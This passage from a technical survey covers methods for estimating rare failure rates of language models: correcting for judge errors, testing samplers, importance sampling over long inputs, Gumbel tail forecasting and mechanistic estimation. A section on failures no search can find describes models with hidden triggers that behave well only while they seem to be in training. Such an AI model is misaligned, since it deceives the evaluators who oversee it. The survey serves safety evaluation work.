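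Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

θ = (m − f)/(r − f)

With the numbers above, it recovers 10⁻⁶ exactly, but only because f is known exactly. To estimate θ to within 10%, the evaluator must know f to within 10⁻⁷, which requires people to label about 10 billion harmless answers. Labelling 100 million answers would measure θ directly with the same precision. For rare failures, it is better to have people check every flagged answer. In a sample of 100 million, they would read about 10,100 flagged answers, of which about 10,000 would be false alarms and 100 would be real failures.

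Checking flagged answers does not find the failures that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, the judge detected only about a fifth of known failure patterns. On one dataset it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true failure rate from that result. The evaluator needs people to label a separate sample, and can use planted failures to estimate r.

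The correction can also mislead when an evaluator compares models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the denominator r − f, known as J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Errors in r and f have a larger effect when J is small, and J can differ between models. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same correction for both models on those questions confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values.

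### Formal tests of a sampler

Computer scientists have developed tests with mathematical guarantees for whether a sampler draws from its stated distribution. They usually measure the error by the *total variation distance* between the actual distribution P and the stated one Q:

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Ordinary samples are not enough to test this distance in a large space, because the number of draws needed to check that a sampler is uniform grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For sequences of 25 GPT-2 tokens, this check needs more than 10⁵⁸ draws.

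The tests become practical if the tester can restrict the sampler to a chosen subset. For example, the tester can have the sampler draw repeatedly from just two sequences. A uniform sampler draws each about half the time, while one that never produces the second always draws the first. A few dozen draws can tell these two samplers apart, however large the full space is.

*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers Using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents Lachesis, a tester for samplers that produce whole numbers. Lachesis restricts the sampler to intervals and uses the smoothness of common distributions. It was up to 1,000 times faster than the previous best method and works even if the range of numbers is infinite.

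These tests are hard to apply to the samplers used to evaluate language models. They require the stated probability of each input, but many energy-based distributions provide only ratios of probabilities. Restricting a Markov chain to a subset also changes how it moves, so a good result for the restricted chain may not apply to the original.

The tolerance of the test matters even more for rare failures. A sampler that omitted the infant-dose region but otherwise matched the reference distribution would differ from it by a total variation distance of only about 9 × 10⁻⁶, so a test with a 1% tolerance would accept it. The number of draws in Lachesis's guarantee grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so tightening the tolerance from 1% to one in a million would require 10¹⁶ times as many draws.

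### What a report should state

Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on how the evaluator searched for failures, scored the answers and drew the samples, as well as on the model. Readers therefore need at least the following details:

- the input space and the reference distribution, including the length of the inputs and any kinds of use left out
- the sampler or proposal, the starting points, the number of draws, the rule for stopping, and whether the final estimate reused draws from tuning
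- the definition of a failure, and the judge's rates of false alarms and missed failures for each model, with the number of human labels behind them
- the estimate and its confidence interval, the number of failures found, the effective sample size and the share carried by the largest weight
- the results of every check, including the planted failures that the sampler missed and any runs that returned zero
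- the number of kinds of failure seen only once, and the distribution that produced them

The evaluator should also report the rate of the failures found separately from the upper limit on the rate of all failures. In the medical example, sampling from the proposal gave an accurate rate for the interaction failures, 10⁻⁶. If the evaluator also made 10,000 direct draws and none failed, as would happen about 90% of the time, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the total failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴. That limit would allow for the infant-dose failures that the proposal missed.

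## How sampling holds up with longer inputs and larger models

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far on short inputs, small models or templates with a few gaps. Sampling directly from the reference distribution is just as accurate for longer inputs, although each run takes more compute. The methods that improve on direct sampling can become inaccurate or too slow. This happens for several separate reasons, and fixing one usually leaves the others in place.

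### Weights that multiply with length

If a proposal changes the token probabilities independently at each position, the weight of an input is the product of its tokens' weights. The average squared weight, or second moment, is likewise the product of the second moments at each position. If each position has a second moment of 1.1, an input of N tokens has one of 1.1ᴺ, and n weighted draws estimate an ordinary average about as precisely as n/1.1ᴺ direct draws.

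A modest change can produce a second moment of 1.1. If half of the tokens at some position are nouns under the reference distribution, and the proposal raises that share to 65%, the second moment is 0.5²/0.65 + 0.5²/0.35 = 1.10.

| Tokens | Second moment | Direct draws that a million weighted draws are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 14,000 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | practically none |

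The effective sample size calculated from the draws may be much larger than the true value, because the proposal hardly ever draws the inputs that carry most of the total weight.

When an evaluator estimates a failure probability, only the weights of the failures matter. Favouring a token that every failure requires reduces the error, while changing the probabilities of tokens that don't affect failure increases it. In the template about two drugs, every word outside the gaps kept its original probability and so had a weight of 1. Changing the probabilities at 25 positions in a 1,000-token input therefore loses no more accuracy than changing them at all 25 positions in a short input.

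Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that the number of draws a reweighted sample needs grows in proportion to the second moment of its weights. Under a condition on the largest weights, no other analysis of the same draws can avoid this. One of their examples suggests how much a proposal can reduce the second moment by making positions depend on each other. The inputs are strings of bits produced by a biased coin, and the evaluator wants the failure rate for every possible bias. If the evaluator draws 1,000 bits from a fair coin and reweights them to a coin that gives 65% ones, the second moment is 1.09¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁷. A better proposal first draws the number of ones and then places them at random positions. Its second moment grows only with the square root of the length, and is at most about 40 for 1,000 bits, whatever the bias.

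Defensive sampling has a similar advantage if the program chooses between the proposal and the reference distribution once per input. With a 10% share for the reference distribution, no weight can exceed 10, whatever the input's length. Angell and colleagues instead mix their altered model with the original one at every token. Every answer the original model could give remains possible, but a 10% share then limits the weight only to 10 per token, or 10¹⁰⁰ for an answer of 100 tokens. Their other precaution works better for long answers. The altered model writes only the start of the answer, and the original model writes the rest without changing the weight. If the second moment grows by 10% per token, switching after 20 tokens keeps it at 6.7 however long the answer is.

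Working in stages makes the error terms add instead of multiply. A program could split 1,000 positions into 40 stages of 25 and, after each stage, keep the cases that look likely to end in failure. Ideally, if the draws within a stage are independent, each stage of n draws adds about 9.8/n to the squared relative error. With 40,000 draws per stage, or 1.6 million in total, the overall error is about 10%. But the program must be able to tell from an unfinished case whether it is likely to end in failure. If it kept cases according to their weights alone, it would be back to sampling directly, with failures as rare as before.

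### Slow mixing and expensive steps

A Markov chain can sample from a distribution with dependent tokens, but it has to move between regions of probable inputs. If every route from a recipe to a piece of computer code passes through text whose average NLL per token is 0.5 higher, that intermediate text is e^12.5 (about 270,000) times less probable at 25 tokens and e^50 (about 5 × 10²¹) times less probable at 100 tokens. Longer texts also offer more routes, which partly offsets this, but nobody knows by how much for a real language model.

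Parallel tempering helps, but it too needs more compute as inputs get longer. The gap between the typical total NLLs at two temperatures grows in proportion to length, while the random variation in each grows only with the square root of length. Neighbouring chains therefore need closer temperatures to keep swapping, so the number of chains typically has to grow with the square root of length.

Each step also takes more compute. Calculating a gradient takes roughly twice as much compute as running the model, so a gradient-guided step takes about as much as three ordinary runs. A sampler that changes one token at a time needs at least 25 steps to replace a 25-token input and 1,000 to replace a 1,000-token input, and each step on the longer input processes 40 times as many tokens. Replacing the longer input once therefore takes at least 1,600 times as much compute, before allowing for any slowdown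 in mixing.

More hardware does not solve this, because the steps of a chain have to run one after another. An evaluator can run several chains at once, but Liu and colleagues warn that two workers updating the same bins of a Wang-Landau histogram produce incorrect counts. Liu and colleagues leave photographs of the size used in ImageNet, a standard image collection, to future work. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values, compared with 784 in an MNIST digit. This raises the largest possible difference between two log counts from about 4,347 to about 835,000.

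### Models behind an interface

Companies usually sell access to their models through an interface that returns text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Without the model's weights, outsiders cannot calculate gradients or build the altered version of the model that Angell and colleagues' method needs. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work could build proposals using only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer, but some interfaces offer neither.

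Evaluators can still reweight inputs through a text-only interface, because they choose both the reference distribution and the proposal. But the text doesn't show how close the model came to failing. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones, and the question will then look as safe as one with no risk. Staged methods therefore need a score that a program can calculate from the text, such as its length.

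### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. If it opens a different file in step 10 of a 50-step task, the remaining 40 steps may go differently, so a Markov chain that changes an early action has to rerun nearly the whole task. Gradients also can't pass through a website or a file system.

Angell and colleagues describe, but have not tested, a way to extend their method to several turns by using a model to simulate the user. The simulated user behaves the same way whether the original or the altered model is answering, so its probabilities cancel, but the weights of the model's own answers multiply. If the weight of each answer has a second moment of 6.7, the combined weight of ten answers has one of about 190 million. For agents, it is probably better to copy promising runs partway through, as long as the tester can save the files and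 other records at that point and restart from them.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their test case, a single token, is unrealistic because a developer could easily filter it out. They worry about behaviours that involve long generated text or interaction with the outside world. They point out that the definition of a failure can be flexible, so an evaluator could define buggy code as code in which a particular judge model reports a bug. Such a definition is precise, but it doesn't make sampling easier.

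### The largest models and longest inputs so far

| Method | Largest or most capable models | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying real conversations | GPT-5.4 | Complete conversations up to a chosen message |
| Counting inputs with Markov chains | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25 tokens (100 for GPT-2) |
| Reweighting free token sequences (Wu and Hilton) | A transformer with 4 layers | 21 to 34 tokens |
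| Reweighting templates | gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | School problems with a few gaps |
| Subset simulation over prompts | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 tokens |
| Reweighting answers (Angell and colleagues) | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Single questions |

The methods used on commercial models so far either sample directly or vary only a small part of the input. None of these studies measured a failure rarer than one in 200,000 in a commercial model. Researchers have estimated far lower probabilities by reweighting answers, but only for single questions to open models that do not reason before answering.

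### Failures that no search can find

Every method in the table except counting has to draw at least one failure to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Drawing a failure from this model is impossible in practice, although the probability of each output is easy to calculate.

More sophisticated methods than direct sampling also fail on a milder version of the example. In this version, the model fails whenever the first 60 bits of the hash are zero, which has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Subset simulation could use the number of leading zeros as its score and easily find inputs with ten of them. But changing even one bit of such an input produces a new hash, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with ten zeros. The later stages, which modify these inputs, are therefore no more likely to find a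 failure than direct sampling. Gradients and importance sampling also fail because similar inputs do not have similar hashes.

People can also deliberately build a model with a hidden trigger that is hard to find by searching. Wu and Hilton are concerned about models that behave well only while they seem to be in training. They propose an input distribution broad enough to give a nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter after release. An evaluator would then estimate how often the model acts catastrophically under that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, or harmless accidents would dominate the estimate.

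### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

An evaluator can avoid searching for a failure by extrapolating from questions on which the model came close to one. Even if a model refuses a question 9,999 times in 10,000, the question has a measurable risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest question among many more than they test:

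1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test question.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The highest scores are assumed to follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme values tend toward under fairly general conditions. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the following example.

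| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

With ten points, the slope could easily be off by 30%, which would change the forecast for 100,000 questions to about 0.5% or 4%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 questions for each. To save compute, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model. They tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the version of each from before safety training. From between 100 and 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The Gumbel forecasts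 were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, with an average error of a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low can give false reassurance, and the Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a smaller test, the team counted actual harmful instructions among 100 to 500 answers per question from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The typical error was a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

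The deployments in these tests were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend to billions of questions, but this requires the tail to keep its shape. If one question in 100,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 questions misses all such questions 99% of the time. In the example above, the forecast for a million questions would then still be 6.5%, although about ten of them would be certain to cause harm, because a straight line through the ten highest scores cannot reveal a separate group of failures further out. Jones and colleagues also did not test what happens when users ask different kinds of question after release.

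Angell and colleagues' estimates can replace the fixed harmful answer with the probability of any harmful answer. They used them to forecast the worst case among unseen questions. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a risk of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n questions has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one question in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a set of 5,000 new questions has a 99.3% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts agreed well with the results at different thresholds.

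The test was fairly easy, though. The researchers had 25 rewrites of each of 309 questions, and randomly put 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. The chance that a given question had no rewrite in the evaluation set was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every "unseen" question was a new wording of one already in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The test is good evidence that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings, but not of new topics. For thresholds above the highest risk in the evaluation set, counting questions gives F(τ) = 1 and a forecast of zero, so the evaluator again needs an assumption about the tail.

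### Estimating from a network's internals

Calculating a probability from the structure of the network could work even where no search can find a failure. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, has made this its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them gives a rough estimate from about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for direct sampling.

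Three million samples would contain each condition only about three times, so the estimate would be accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. About 300 million samples would give a relative error near 10%. Dependence between the conditions could cause a much larger error. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The samples would reveal this only if they included a catastrophe.

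The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for every kind of network there is a method that estimates average outputs by reasoning from the network's structure, and is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same compute. The method may use an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the network's list of parameters and need not make sense to a person. The method must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

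The organisation calls such a method "mechanistic" but has not formally defined the term. It gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ. Random sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic method with a starting estimate of 0 and no explanation for the 1s should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no basis for extending the tested results to the other inputs.

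*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simple networks with random weights. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The network's inputs follow a normal distribution. If the input to that zeroing function is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 0.399, which a formula gives without any samples.

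The program follows the distribution through the network in this way, layer by layer. It describes the distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. The team proved that, for a fixed depth and small enough errors, the best version needs about n times less compute than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the function that sets negative numbers to zero.

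In networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, tracking cumulants up to order 4 was worse than sampling. The team also estimated how often an output of the last hidden layer exceeded a high threshold. Using about as much compute as 5,695 direct samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, compared with the roughly 1,000% that direct sampling would have had. The method still beat the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

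These estimates assume that a few low-order cumulants describe the distribution well enough, even in the tail. That is reasonable for a wide random network, where many independent weights average out. Training adjusts the weights to suit a task, so the assumption may fail for a trained network. A trained mechanism that acts on one input in a billion would hardly change the low-order cumulants, so the estimate could miss it completely.

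Work on trained networks is at a much earlier stage. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for a 10-parameter network, using the angle between its decision boundary and the correct one, and this was very close to the measured rate. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on a 32-parameter network. They have not yet matched it on a 432-parameter network and would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

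*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the 2026 work, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that trained networks will be much harder. The organisation has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. For now, evaluators of real language models can use only the simple extrapolations, such as quadratic logit decomposition.

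### When finite tests can certify a capability

Companies often test a model on a finite list of cases, then claim that it can do something in general, such as add numbers or refuse dangerous requests. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when such tests can justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. Their answer depends on whether the claim is about the average or about every case.

A single reweighted sample can certify averages for several groups of users if the groups' questions overlap. The number of draws then depends on the largest second moment among the groups, with an extra factor that grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of groups. Without any overlap, m groups need about m times as many draws as one. The earlier example of pharmacists, the general public and programmers is a favourable case. If each group asks the same dose questions and the same other questions in different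 proportions, a sample with 25% dose questions has a second moment of at most 1.33 for all three.

The guarantee limits the absolute error, so it is of little use for rare failures. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% means an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁷, which takes at least 10¹⁴ draws by the formula. Direct Monte Carlo needs only about 10⁸ draws, because rare failures have a small variance, which the formula doesn't account for. The evaluator must also know how probable each question is in every group.

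Sampling cannot guarantee an accurate count of failing inputs for every model. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski consider models that are small logic circuits and an evaluator who sees only their outputs. With 100-bit inputs, even 10²³ tests cannot reliably determine the number of failing inputs to within a million. The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2,000,001 consecutive inputs. Two comparisons are enough to recognise the block, so the faulty circuit is also small. The tests will probably all miss the block, and any estimate the evaluator gives will then be wrong by more than a million for at least one of the two circuits.

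This is less alarming when expressed as a rate. The block makes up about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of the input space, and the rule of three implies that 10²³ random tests with no failures cannot rule out a share that small. The theorem also shows that neither choosing each test based on earlier results nor knowing that the model is small helps. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. The theorem does not apply to an evaluator who can look inside the model, because the two comparisons would be visible in the circuit.

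Some kinds of model are much easier to certify because a model that fails on any input must fail on many. For example, a parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a model is known to be a parity function, 20 random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. Nobody has shown that language models have this property, and the template experiments suggest they don't, since most of the failures there came from a few values.
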